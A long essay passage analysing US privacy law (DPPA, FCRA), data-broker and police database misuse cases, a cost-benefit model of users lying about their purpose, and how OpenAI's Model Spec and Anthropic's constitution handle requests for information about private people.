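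Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the letters had plainly served the lawsuit. The lawyers used the reply card to ask which dealer had sold the car and how much it had charged in fees, as an investigator would, and also to invite the recipient to join. She asked how a court should decide when the two purposes are equal. She imagined a lawyer who represents a hit-and-run victim and traces another driver hit by the same car. The lawyer ought to contact that driver as a witness, but the driver is also a possible client. Ginsburg would have asked only whether the use concerned a real dispute between identified parties that was under way or about to begin.

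The results of the original lawsuit support Ginsburg's position. The state court declared that the dealers had broken the law, and more than 30,000 overcharged buyers got money from settlements. Many of them had presumably received the letters. But the lawyers faced a claim that Ginsburg put at about $200 million. At $2,500 for each of 34,000 people, the total would be $85 million, so her figure presumably counts more than one violation per person.

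Ginsburg's test would also be easier to apply before releasing anything, because a clerk can look up whether a lawsuit exists but not the lawyer's main purpose. But a determined person can satisfy it. Anna's former partner could pass by filing a real lawsuit against her, whereas a court that examined his predominant purpose might notice why he had filed it.

Applying Kennedy's test requires evidence that mostly appears after the records are released. The courts had the letters, the reply cards and one recipient's account of an aggressive phone sales pitch, while the motor-vehicle department had only the requests. An assistant would be in the department's position. A user might sincerely want to know whether Anna is safe to meet but also be jealous of people she dated before, and will probably mention only the safety concern.

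### Whether each fact has to serve the purpose

Even a single, honest purpose may justify releasing some facts but not others. In 2010, a police officer in the Chicago suburb of Palatine put a parking ticket face down under the windshield wiper of Jason Senne's car, which was parked on the street. The ticket listed Senne's name, address, date of birth, sex, height, weight and driver's license number, and he sued the village under the DPPA.

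The Driver's Privacy Protection Act lets police use motor-vehicle records to issue tickets, but that purpose may not justify printing every detail from the record, such as the driver's weight. In 2012 the full 7th Circuit appeals court held that a village made a disclosure under the Act when it left a parking ticket with such details on a car. It sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether the village had actually used all of the disclosed information for a permitted purpose. Three dissenting judges warned that the village could owe as much as $80 million, according to the ABA Journal's *En Banc 7th Circuit Says Parking Tickets May Violate Privacy Statute*.

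The police chief then gave reasons for the details on the ticket. When someone takes a ticket to the police station to dispute it, the description helps the officer on duty tell the person named on it from, say, his teenage son. Drivers who have forgotten their licenses sometimes identify themselves with an old ticket from the glove compartment. An outdated address on the ticket reminds the driver to correct the record, as happened to Senne.

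Senne didn't contest this testimony but argued that the police hadn't used the information on his own ticket in these ways. In *Senne v. Village of Palatine, Illinois*, Posner (2015), who had dissented in 2012, ruled for the village because the Act permits disclosure "for use" in a listed activity. He wrote that a person who buys an umbrella for use in the rain has bought it for that purpose even if it never rains. He added that putting the same details in a newspaper or on a billboard would be unnecessary and an offensive invasion of privacy, whereas a ticket face down on a windshield does negligible harm.

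This reading is sensible for a parking ticket, but it also permits much larger disclosures. Posner relied partly on an earlier decision that let West Publishing obtain and store motor-vehicle records in bulk, to sell later to customers with permitted uses. Under that arrangement, the state may release records before there is any customer whose purpose justifies the release. Hutchinson, writing in the *Seventh Circuit Review* while Senne's case was pending, argued that courts were finding unintended loopholes in the exceptions.

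The stricter question from 2012 seems more useful for an assistant compiling a profile. The person with the date has a good reason to confirm Anna's name and job, but hardly needs to know when she swims. If an item is acceptable whenever it could conceivably serve the purpose, the asker can usually find a reason to include it.

### A newspaper without a listed purpose

The list of permitted uses doesn't mention journalism. In 2004 a young man died after an altercation with a nephew of Richard M. Daley, then Chicago's mayor. The police put the nephew in a lineup with five officers who resembled him. The eyewitnesses failed to identify him, and the police declined to charge him. The *Chicago Sun-Times* suspected that the officers looked too much like him for the lineup to be reliable.

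In 2011 the newspaper published photographs of the lineup and the officers' names, which it had obtained through a public-records request. It added each officer's month and year of birth, height, weight, hair color and eye color from the state's motor-vehicle records, and the officers sued.

Flaum (2015) let the officers' case proceed in *Dahlstrom v. Sun-Times Media, LLC*. The judge held that the physical details were personal information because they help identify someone and could help a stalker do so. The judge also held that the newspaper had violated the Act by obtaining them, but declined to consider at that stage whether Illinois law might have authorized the use.

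The newspaper argued that this violated the First Amendment. Flaum answered that the press has no constitutional right to government records that are closed to the public, so Congress could forbid the newspaper to obtain them. The ban on publishing the details needed a stronger justification because it restricted speech. Flaum held that it was justified because it protected the officers and deterred newspapers from obtaining the data, which they have little use for if they can't print it. The details also added little to the story, because readers could see most of them in the photographs. He left open whether a newspaper could publish unlawfully obtained information of greater public importance.

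The newspaper was pursuing a serious story. A court later appointed a special prosecutor, and in 2014 the nephew pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. But the Act has no exception for important stories or for checking whether a date is safe.

The Act still leaves reporters free to get the same facts elsewhere. The *Sun-Times* could have printed the officers' heights and eye colors if a reporter had observed the officers in person. Flaum relied on this when he found the burden on the press acceptable. A law that required a purpose for compiling facts from the open web would be harder to defend on that ground, because it would restrict the other sources too. A company that sets such a rule for its own assistant doesn't face the same constitutional problem, since the First Amendment restrains the government.

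### The two laws side by side

| | FCRA | DPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Covered data | Information on credit, character or way of life, used or meant for decisions on credit, insurance, employment and similar matters | Information that identifies a person and comes from a state motor-vehicle record |
| Who decides | The consumer reporting agency | The state motor-vehicle department, and later anyone who resells the record |
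| Proof required | Buyers identify themselves and certify their purpose; the agency makes a reasonable effort to verify new buyers | The Act sets no general standard; requesters who rely on the subject's written consent must show that they have it |
| Records | Resellers tell the agency who the final user is and what the purpose is | Most resellers record each recipient and purpose and keep the records for five years |
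| Penalties | Statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, punitive damages and government penalties | Damages of at least $2,500, punitive damages and criminal fines; up to $5,000 a day for noncompliant departments |
| Subject's rights | To see the file, dispute errors, authorize reports for employment and receive notice of some adverse decisions | To withhold consent for marketing and sue over misuse, but not to receive notice of a release |

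The DPPA's minimum damages are higher, but the FCRA does more to establish the purpose before information is released. The South Carolina lawyers only had to cite the right subsection. Certification under the FCRA would at least have made them commit to a purpose before they mailed the letters.

People are also more likely to learn that their information was released under the FCRA than under the DPPA, at least when the buyer is an employer. If Anna's former partner gets her address from a motor-vehicle office, the DPPA doesn't require anyone to tell her, and she may not find out until he comes to her door.

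## When a stated purpose can be believed

If the assistant asks everyone who wants information about Anna why they want it, her former partner can claim to have a date with her on Friday.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If an assistant asks a man which Anna he means, he has good reason to answer correctly, since a wrong answer gets him a stranger's profile. But if he is Anna's former partner and is hiding his purpose, he wants the assistant to believe a false answer about why he is looking her up. He will say "I have a date with her" if that works, and so will anyone else who has learned that it works. Once honest and dishonest users all give the same answer, the assistant can't use it to tell them apart.

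Asking people their purpose separates honest askers from dishonest ones only if lying is harder or riskier than telling the truth. Charging everyone for access doesn't make it so. A $50 fee turns away the people who care least about the answer. It won't stop a man who has spent a year looking for a particular woman, but it may well stop someone who wants to look up a date.

### What a liar stands to gain and lose

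Someone thinking of lying can compare what he expects to gain with what he expects to pay. Lying is worthwhile for him if

*s × G > c + p × L*

Here *G* is what the information is worth to him, *s* is the chance that the lie works, *c* is the cost of preparing it, *p* is the chance that someone catches him, and *L* is what he loses if they do. With a bare question, *s* is close to 1 and everything on the right is close to zero. Safeguards change the terms in different ways:

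- *Identity* raises *p* but usually does little to *s*.
- *Verification* lowers *s*. It also raises *c*, since the liar may now need forged papers or a rented office.
- *Records* raise *p* by preserving what he claimed and what he received.
- *Audit* raises *p* further, because somebody actually reads the records and compares them with other evidence.
- *Penalties* raise *L*.

Suppose an identity thief values a stranger's credit report at $500. His lie about why he wants it always works, but it costs $50 to prepare and carries a $10,000 fine if he is caught. If the authorities catch one such lie in a hundred, his expected cost is $150, so lying is worthwhile. If they catch one in ten, it is $1,050, more than the report is worth to him. The expected fine is the chance of being caught (*p*) multiplied by the fine (*L*), so even a huge fine won't deter him if nobody checks for lies.

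Verification also burdens honest askers, who have to spend time on it and give up some of their own privacy. Audits and penalties burden them much less, as long as the auditors don't make many mistakes.

### Forged businesses at ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint, the data broker that paid $10 million for selling reports to identity thieves, asked applicants for more than a stated purpose. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006), each applicant had to submit documents showing that it was a legitimate business with a lawful purpose. The thieves submitted documents too, and ChoicePoint approved their applications.

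The company told consumers that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process." The FTC alleged that the company accepted overdue utility bills as proof of a business address, telephone bills that showed a residential rate, and incorporation papers that listed the business as suspended or inactive. Some applicants left out their last names, and supposedly separate companies faxed applications from the same public machines.

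ChoicePoint often had the evidence it needed to reject the thieves, but it didn't compare one document with another. Collecting paperwork cost the thieves only the price of a fax and a mailbox, and barely lowered their chances of success.

Some ChoicePoint subscribers' later behavior gave more reason to doubt their stated purposes. One subscriber claimed to lease apartments but ordered far more consumer reports than it had apartments. Another had a disconnected telephone and a false address, gave a credit card number in an unrelated person's name, and paid only by money orders from several issuers. ChoicePoint kept supplying both, and the FTC alleged that it failed to monitor subscribers properly even after law enforcement began sending it subpoenas in 2001 about fraudulent accounts.

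In February 2005, as California law required, ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that it might have given their information to people with no lawful purpose. It later notified another 128,000 people. Thieves had obtained Social Security numbers, dates of birth and nearly 10,000 credit reports, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed.

ChoicePoint settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $5 million to compensate consumers on top of the $10 million penalty, a total of about $92 for each person notified. The settlement also required it to visit some applicants' premises, audit how subscribers used consumer reports, and hire independent security auditors every two years for 20 years.

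These penalties fell on the seller, so they did little to raise *L* for the thieves, but they gave ChoicePoint a reason to check applications. A broker is probably a better target for penalties than the thieves, because it can be found and made to pay. It also sees every application, whereas each victim sees only the damage to her own credit.

Under the Federal Trade Commission staff's 2011 guidance, a standing certification isn't enough for customers whose purposes vary, such as lawyers and private investigators. They must certify their purpose for each order, since one order may be for a listed purpose and the next may not. People who use an AI assistant are more like these customers, because the same user can ask about a prospective business partner one day and an ex-girlfriend the next.

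### The sale of Amy Boyer's workplace

Liam Youens had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since they attended high school together in New Hampshire. On July 29, 1999, he asked Docusearch, an internet information broker, for her date of birth. He gave his own name, address and telephone number and paid by credit card.

Over the next six weeks he ordered her Social Security number, her home address, which he already had, and her work address. He paid $204 in total, after one refund. Docusearch got the work address through a subcontractor, who called Boyer. EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case* recounts that the caller pretended to be from Boyer's insurance company and said she needed to verify the address to send a refund.

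Docusearch gave Youens the address on September 8. On October 15 he drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, then killed himself.

Boyer's mother sued Docusearch in federal court, and the judge asked the state's highest court to settle several questions of state law. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court had to decide whether a broker owes anything to the person whose information it sells. It reasoned as follows:

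1. Everyone must take reasonable care not to expose other people to an unreasonable risk of harm.
2. Private citizens generally don't have to protect others from crimes by third parties, because they may assume that people will obey the law.
3. There is an exception for someone whose own conduct creates a special temptation and opportunity for crime.
4. Stalkers sometimes hire investigators to find their victims. The court cited a survey from the 1990s which estimated that about a million American women and 371,000 men were victims of stalking each year. Selling personal information also exposes people to identity theft.
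5. These crimes are foreseeable enough that an investigator or broker must take reasonable care when disclosing someone's personal information to a client.

The court added that this was "especially true" when the seller knows neither the client nor the client's purpose. One of Docusearch's owners had called Youens on the day of his first order, but couldn't remember why and guessed that it was to verify the order. A second call lasted less than a minute.

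The duty applies even to information that isn't secret. The court held that people can reasonably expect their Social Security numbers to remain private, but not their work addresses, because anyone can see where a person goes to work. Boyer's estate therefore couldn't sue over the work address as an intrusion into something private, but Docusearch still owed her reasonable care in disclosing it. An assistant that compiles public facts can do the same kind of harm, so the distinction is useful well beyond brokers.

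The court only answered the questions that the federal judge had sent. It didn't say what reasonable care would have required, or decide whether Docusearch had been careless or had caused Boyer's death. It therefore didn't find the company liable, although Sweet (2003) wrote in *Can the Internet Kill?* that it had.

Docusearch argued that it couldn't have foreseen a murder and that nobody should expect a broker to search courthouse records on each client. UNH Magazine's *Alumni Profiles* reports that such a search would have turned up two misdemeanor complaints against Youens, both dismissed, so even a careful clerk might have approved his request.

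Youens had left better evidence on his website, where he wrote about stalking and killing Boyer. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2002) noted in its *Remsburg v. Docusearch* order that Docusearch hadn't known about the site, and that the record didn't show whether a search engine could have found it. Sweet thought it alarming that a company so good at uncovering strangers' lives had missed it. He contrasted brokers with gun dealers, who must run background checks that look for convictions and restraining orders. But he doubted that Youens needed the work address, since Youens knew where Boyer lived and could have followed her.

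Youens's real name and credit card would have led the police to him, which is what identity checks are for, but by then he was dead. Someone who plans to die has little left to lose, so neither *p* nor *L* deters him. Asking about his purpose might not have helped either, because he could have truthfully said that he was looking for someone from high school.

Boyer might have been able to tell Docusearch who its client was, but Docusearch's subcontractor used its phone call with her to deceive her.

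*Remsburg* gives AI companies a reason to ask about purpose, even though the FCRA gives them a reason not to. If a company doesn't ask and a user turns out to be a stalker, a court might consider the company careless. The decision applies New Hampshire law to people who sell information for a living, so it is a warning to AI companies, not a rule for them.

### People who already have access

Police officers are a harder test of safeguards than Youens was. Their employers know who they are, the databases log their searches, and an officer who lies can lose his job or go to jail. By the formula above, they should rarely lie.

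In 2013 the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor examined the log of police searches in the state's driver's license records. It reported that over half of the users had made questionable searches in a single year. They had looked up people who shared their name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex. This doesn't prove misuse, since an officer with a common surname will stop many drivers who share it.

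State records documented at least 88 definite cases of misuse, some by officers who wanted friends' addresses or information about co-workers. Yet MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports that the state's Department of Public Safety disclosed only "a small handful" of disciplinary cases from 2013 to 2015. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be combined into a punishment rate. The auditor's follow-up, *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases*, offers one likely reason for the gap: the agencies in charge had the records but had done little monitoring and had no written policy on sanctions.

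More recent cases involve Flock Safety, a company whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and let police search for a license plate. Officers are supposed to enter a reason for each search. Authorities have accused three officers of using the system to follow women they were or had been involved with:

| Police department | Alleged searches | Reason entered | How the searches came to light |
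|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179, including some for the woman's former partner | "Investigation" | A victim checked a website that publishes search logs |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | A drug investigation | An automated audit flagged them |
| Haines City, Florida | 717 | Road rage, theft, drugs and several others | A newspaper contacted the officer's wife |

Milwaukee's policy required a case number and an investigative purpose, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police officer charged in Flock camera misuse case*, but the system accepted the single word every time. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that 241 of the Kentucky searches took place while the woman had a protection order against the officer. Having to state a reason stopped none of the searches in the table.

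Action followed quickly, though, once someone checked the logs. The audit tool in Kentucky flagged the searches on a Monday, and the officer was in custody by Tuesday. The victim in Milwaukee could expose the searches only because outsiders could read the logs. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) reports that Flock has since begun removing identifying details from the logs, so the same victim would now find nothing.

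Flock has also said that it will require a criminal case number for every search and automatically review all searches for abnormal activity. A case number is much better than a stated reason. An officer can type "drug investigation" for any search, but a supervisor can look up a case number and see whether the plate has anything to do with the case.

Nobody can calculate from these reports how often people who lie about their purpose get punished, because lies that go unnoticed don't appear in them. 99 Jamz's *Affidavit* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers to spy on people, and the newspaper soon added more than a dozen cases. One officer in Wisconsin got six months in jail. Ingraham (2026), in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, put the number of such stalking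 cases in the dozens by August. The totals grew quickly once reporters started counting, which suggests that many earlier lies went undetected.

An AI company would usually know less about its users than a police department knows about its officers, and would have less power to punish them. It could close a user's account, but that is a mild penalty if the user can open another.

### One thousand requests

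Even a check that stops some malicious people may not stop enough of them. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to research someone, and 20 of them are malicious. The assistant asks everyone for a reason and accepts any plausible answer. Suppose this stops 25% of the malicious users but also loses 15% of the honest ones, because they find the question intrusive or answer it clumsily. The assistant then turns away 5 malicious users and 147 honest ones. Of the 848 people it still helps, 15 are malicious, so their share has fallen only from 2% to about 1.8%.

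Now suppose the assistant verifies the reason. It again loses 15% of the honest users but stops 90% of the malicious ones, so 2 get through. Those 2 make up about 0.24% of the people it helps.

Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. If an honest use does one unit of good and a misuse does 100 units of harm, helping is justified only when there are more than 100 honest users for every malicious one, so fewer than about 1% of users can be malicious.

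| Policy | Honest users helped | Malicious users helped | Malicious share | Good minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 980 | 20 | 2.0% | −1,020 |
| Bare question | 833 | 15 | 1.8% | −667 |
| Verified check | 833 | 2 | 0.24% | +633 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Asking for a purpose without verifying the answer is better than helping everyone, since it gains 500 units by preventing 5 misuses and gives up 147 by losing 147 honest users. Refusing everyone would be better still, and helping is worthwhile only if the purpose is verified.

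The odds start at 49 honest users for each malicious one. A check multiplies these odds by the fraction of honest users who pass it, divided by the fraction of malicious users who pass it. For the bare question, this is 0.85 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.13, which raises the odds to about 56 to 1. For the verified check, it is 0.85 ÷ 0.10, or 8.5, which raises the same starting odds to about 417 to 1.

Other assumptions give other results. Each row below changes one assumption and shows good minus harm:

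| Change | Help everyone | Bare question | Verified check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misuse does 40 units of harm | +180 | +233 | +753 |
| One misuse does 20 units of harm | +580 | +533 | +793 |
| Only 2 requests are malicious | +798 | +698 | +828 |
| 100 requests are malicious | −9,100 | −6,735 | −235 |
| The verified check loses 60% of honest users | −1,020 | −667 | +192 |
| The bare question stops only 5% of malicious users | −1,020 | −1,067 | +633 |

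If 20 in 1,000 requests are malicious, asking users their purpose without checking the answer is better than both helping everyone and refusing everyone only when one misuse does about 29 to 56 times as much harm as one honest use does good. Helping everyone is better when misuse is less harmful than this, because asking loses more good than the harm it prevents, and refusing everyone is better when misuse is more harmful, because too many malicious users still get help after being asked.

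The last row shows the most worrying case. If malicious users learn what to say and honest ones are still put off, the malicious share rises to about 2.2%, so asking a bare question is worse than not asking. The officers' false reasons suggest that determined people can realistically learn what to say.

In the example, verification fails when one request in ten is malicious. If a misuse does only 20 units of harm and verification drives away 60% of honest users, the assistant would do better to help everyone without verification. The example also counts every stopped request as a harm prevented, although some of the people turned away will find the same facts elsewhere.

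### The case for asking anyway

There are still good reasons to ask, even when the assistant can't check the answer.

People with bad purposes are often less careful than we would expect rational liars to be. Youens wrote his plans on a public website, and the thieves who applied to ChoicePoint submitted papers that contradicted one another. But Youens didn't write his plans on the order form, and ChoicePoint approved the thieves anyway, so we can't tell from these cases how many careless liars a single question would catch.

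A question also makes the user pause, which might stop someone acting on a jealousy they would regret by morning. None of the cases above tests this idea. Youens kept ordering for six weeks and then waited another five weeks, and the officer in Kentucky could have reconsidered more than 2,000 times. But these cases are a poor sample, because someone who dropped the idea after a single question wouldn't appear in a police report.

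The evidence is stronger that recording a false reason helps to expose it later. In Florida, investigators compared the officer's stated reasons with police records and found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation. The subscriber that claimed to lease apartments had told ChoicePoint how many it had, so ChoicePoint could have noticed that the subscriber was ordering too many reports. In each case the lie was specific and somebody had other facts to compare it with. "I have a date on Friday" gives an auditor much less to check. But if the same user says it about Anna every week for three months, even an automated review could flag the pattern.

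Keeping records also puts honest users at risk, because a log of everyone's reasons for looking people up would be sensitive. A reporter's entries, for example, could expose an unpublished story.

The best argument for asking is that the answer can help the assistant limit its research to what the person needs. Someone who has a date with Anna may need to confirm her name, photograph and job, but not her workplace address, which was what Youens used. The investor mainly needs her business history.

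Narrowing the assistant's answers works even if the assistant doesn't believe the user's stated purpose. Suppose that in the original example, narrower answers give honest users 90% of the benefit and reduce the harm of each misuse from 100 units to 30. Simply asking why then produces about 750 units of good and 450 of harm, a net gain of 300 instead of a net loss of 667. These numbers are also invented, but they show that limiting what liars receive can matter more than catching them.

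However, the assistant must use the stated purpose only to withhold facts it would otherwise share. If a user can get Anna's home address by saying "I need to serve her with court papers," her former partner will say that. If he says instead that he has a date with her on Friday, he should get only facts that would help him on a date, such as what she looks like, which he already knows.

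## What assistants do now when asked about a person

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already tells its models to treat a stated purpose roughly this way. They can withhold help they would otherwise have given if a user reveals a bad reason, but they should not give out private information about Anna because a user offers a good one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, leaves more to the model's judgment. Both companies publish their instructions and admit that their models don't always follow them.

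### OpenAI's rule on private information

OpenAI's instructions for its models are in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a December 2025 version with principles for users under 18, and the newest version dates from October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the changes, which include a new section on using context and memory with respect for privacy. The summary mentions no change to the older rule on requests for information about other people, so the October 2025 wording is probably still a good guide.

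OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits models from responding to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. A fact can therefore still count as private after the public has seen it. For public figures, models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. They should also cite sources for personal data where possible, which might help a user notice that a bankruptcy record belongs to someone else with the same name.

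The company illustrates the rule with several examples:

| Request | Reason the user gives | Answer OpenAI wants | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office phone number and email of Toronto's mayor | None | Provide them | The mayor's public role |
| The mayor's personal cell phone number | None | Decline, and offer official channels | The content |
| Real estate agents in Plano, Texas | None | Provide names and contact details | The agents' public role |
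| Contact and financial details of everyone who works at a company called Acme | A business partnership | Decline the private details, and suggest another way to make contact | The content |
| Names, class years and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user uploads | None | Provide them | The user already has the file |

The same type of information can be acceptable in one case and not in another. A real estate agent's phone number is fine because agents want strangers to call them, but the Acme employees' phone numbers are not.

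The Acme user gives a reason that most people would accept. The model still doesn't provide any home addresses, but it responds to the reason by suggesting how to start a conversation about a partnership. OpenAI marks a flat refusal here as a violation. It also marks as a violation an answer in which the model sets out to collect employees' names from professional networking sites and work out their email and home addresses. That comes close to a ban on compilations, but the same answer also looks for Social Security numbers and credit card details, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI objects to the compiling itself.

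The person with the date and the former partner are both private people looking up another private person, a case none of these examples covers.

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. Companies that build products on its models can override some of them, and users can override others, but no message in a conversation can override those at the top, which OpenAI calls the root level. The privacy rule is at that level, so, as the policy is written, a firm that sells research to licensed investigators can't switch it off by telling the model who its customers are. Under the DPPA, by contrast, a licensed investigator can get a driver's record for any purpose the law lists.

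When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Suppose a friend of Anna's learns that the former partner is driving to her town, and asks for Anna's new address to warn her. The rule to try to prevent imminent harm is also root-level, so the two rules conflict. The model would presumably advise the friend to call the police but would not give out the address.

### Context without exceptions

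OpenAI writes that whether information is private or sensitive "depends in part on context." It also classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, and allows no contextual exceptions for restricted content apart from one for material that the user supplies. These statements seem to contradict each other, but they make sense as two steps:

1. The model decides whether the information is private. Context matters here, including who the subject is and how people normally share information of that type.
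2. If the information is private, the model withholds it whatever the user's reason. OpenAI writes that there is no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate.

In Nissenbaum's terms, assistants' responses depend mostly on the subject and the information type, and very little on the recipient and the transmission principle. The FCRA also has a second step, but there a listed purpose allows the information to be released.

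A user could try to introduce purpose at the first step by arguing that Anna's address isn't private when the person asking is serving court papers. The phrase about context is vague enough that a model might accept this. But then users could restate any good cause as an argument about what counts as private, and forbidding good-cause exceptions would achieve nothing.

The other main kind of restricted content is dangerous instructions, such as how to make a biological weapon. Almost anyone could do harm with these, so it makes sense to withhold them without asking who wants them. But only one man is a danger to Anna if he has her address. Her sister, her dentist and many delivery drivers can have it without harming her, and a rule with no exceptions blocks them all in order to stop him. The sister can ask Anna for it, but a reporter who wants to visit Anna to get her side of the story may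 not be able to.

### Why the model asks about the mayor

Intent does matter elsewhere in OpenAI's rules. If a user indicates an illicit purpose, the model should refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another conversation. In OpenAI's example, the model should tell a user the volume of a spherical bomb, since this is a school geometry problem, but should refuse if the user wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. OpenAI says that helping in the second case would implicitly endorse what the user is doing.

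So if Anna's former partner writes that he wants to punish her for leaving him, the model should refuse to tell him even which company she runs. If he starts a new conversation and leaves that out, the model will probably tell him. The rule applies only to people who volunteer their plans, so it might not have stopped Liam Youens, who didn't mention his in his orders to Docusearch.

When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intent and help. OpenAI also says the model should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In one of its examples of a bad answer, the model asks the user with the geometry problem whether he intends to build the bomb. OpenAI doesn't explain this ban, but someone planning to build a bomb would be unlikely to admit it.

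In the mayor example, which seems to conflict with that, the model declines to provide the personal cell phone number and then invites the user to state the purpose of the contact, but no answer will reverse the refusal. The model uses the purpose to choose which official channel to suggest, since a question about potholes and a request for an interview probably belong in different offices. A user who lies about the purpose gets the number of the wrong office. In the formula for when lying is worthwhile, *G* is therefore close to zero, so it hardly matters that the lie always works.

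OpenAI accounts for users who lie in another rule, which bars its models from writing political persuasion tailored to a specific person. In one example, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is leaning toward one candidate, and he asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him only general arguments, even though tailoring them at his request sounds harmless. It explains that otherwise anyone could get around the policy by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

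The same reasoning applies to someone who claims to be Anna and asks what a stranger could find out about her. A consumer reporting agency that receives Anna's written instructions can verify who signed them, but an assistant usually has only the user's word.

### Files the user already has

The alumni directory illustrates the one exception for private information, which lets the model summarize, translate, reformat or analyze material that the user supplies directly. OpenAI argues that transforming this material adds minimal risk because the user already has it, and that other tools could often do the same job. The model should assume that the user has permission to share the file.

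The exception is narrow because the model may not add private material of its own or use a link or title from the user to retrieve any. It may put phone numbers into a spreadsheet for a user who supplies a copy of the directory, but it may not retrieve the directory for someone who knows only where to find it. OpenAI plainly gives weight to what the user already has, whether or not a refusal accomplishes much when the information is available elsewhere.

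The justification works well for a spreadsheet but poorly when the model combines facts about a person. Suppose Anna's former partner pastes in the four pages that reveal her Thursday evening routine and asks when she is likely to be alone. Everything in the answer comes from his own material, but the answer is much more dangerous than the pages. OpenAI forbids the model to infer missing parts of disallowed content, but that rule doesn't cover a swimming timetable, which is neither disallowed nor incomplete. The model would probably still recognize the problem from his question, but it might not if he asked only for a summary of Anna's weekly routine.

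OpenAI writes that a model often lacks the context to judge whether a user is misusing someone's data, so the company may also block specific requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports. It gives a similar explanation for spam and scams, which depend on what people do with an answer once they have it. OpenAI therefore relies on its own monitoring to check how people use answers, much as the FCRA relies partly on audits of subscribers.

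### The October 2026 version

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret their instructions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care.

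In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with basically the same ranking of instructions. But when OpenAI explains what the root level is for, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. thezvi considers this a bad change. For Anna, the two harms are hard to separate, because the physical harm would come from exposing where she spends her Thursday evenings.

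Most of the new privacy guidance concerns information the model already has. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who once told ChatGPT that she was pregnant and now wants to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. Another user's friend, Leo, recently stopped drinking. For Leo's birthday, the model should write an invitation that suggests ramen and mini-golf without giving the reason.

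OpenAI has even adopted Nissenbaum's vocabulary. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model knows from an old order confirmation that the user has a peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before adding a note to the order. If it adds the note without asking, OpenAI labels the answer as one that "doesn't respect contextual integrity." (thezvi wonders why anyone with a severe peanut allergy would order pad thai.)

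Like Anna, Leo is absent and hasn't agreed to anything. But the model has a lot of information about his case, including who passed on the news, the fact that it came up in private, and who will read the invitation. From this it can determine that the two information flows don't match. When a stranger asks about Anna, the model has her name and little else. Contextual integrity is much easier to apply to a secret that a model might leak than to a stranger's question.

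OpenAI's new guidance on reflection could help with some requests to look up a person. Its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. OpenAI tells the model to raise such concerns without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. A model could do the same when someone wants to look up an ex late at night.

Memory might also reveal a purpose that the user hasn't stated. If a man spent the spring complaining to ChatGPT that Anna had left him, his claim in October to have a first date with her is hard to believe. His complaints are better evidence than anything he says when making the request, because he had no reason to lie in the spring. However, OpenAI doesn't want models to silently bias their answers because of what they know about a user. If the model remembers the breakup and withholds information, it's unclear whether it should tell him why.

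thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The older privacy examples have the same weakness. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should hand out strangers' credit card numbers. A useful example would be a landlord's name, a teacher's old arrest, or the town where a woman moved last year.

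### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody anticipated and may teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

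If a rule required Claude to always ask why someone wants information, the model might learn that the question is a formality to protect Anthropic and stop paying attention to the answer. ChoicePoint's staff seem to have treated their paperwork in much the same way.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. Rules make the most sense when errors would do serious harm, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

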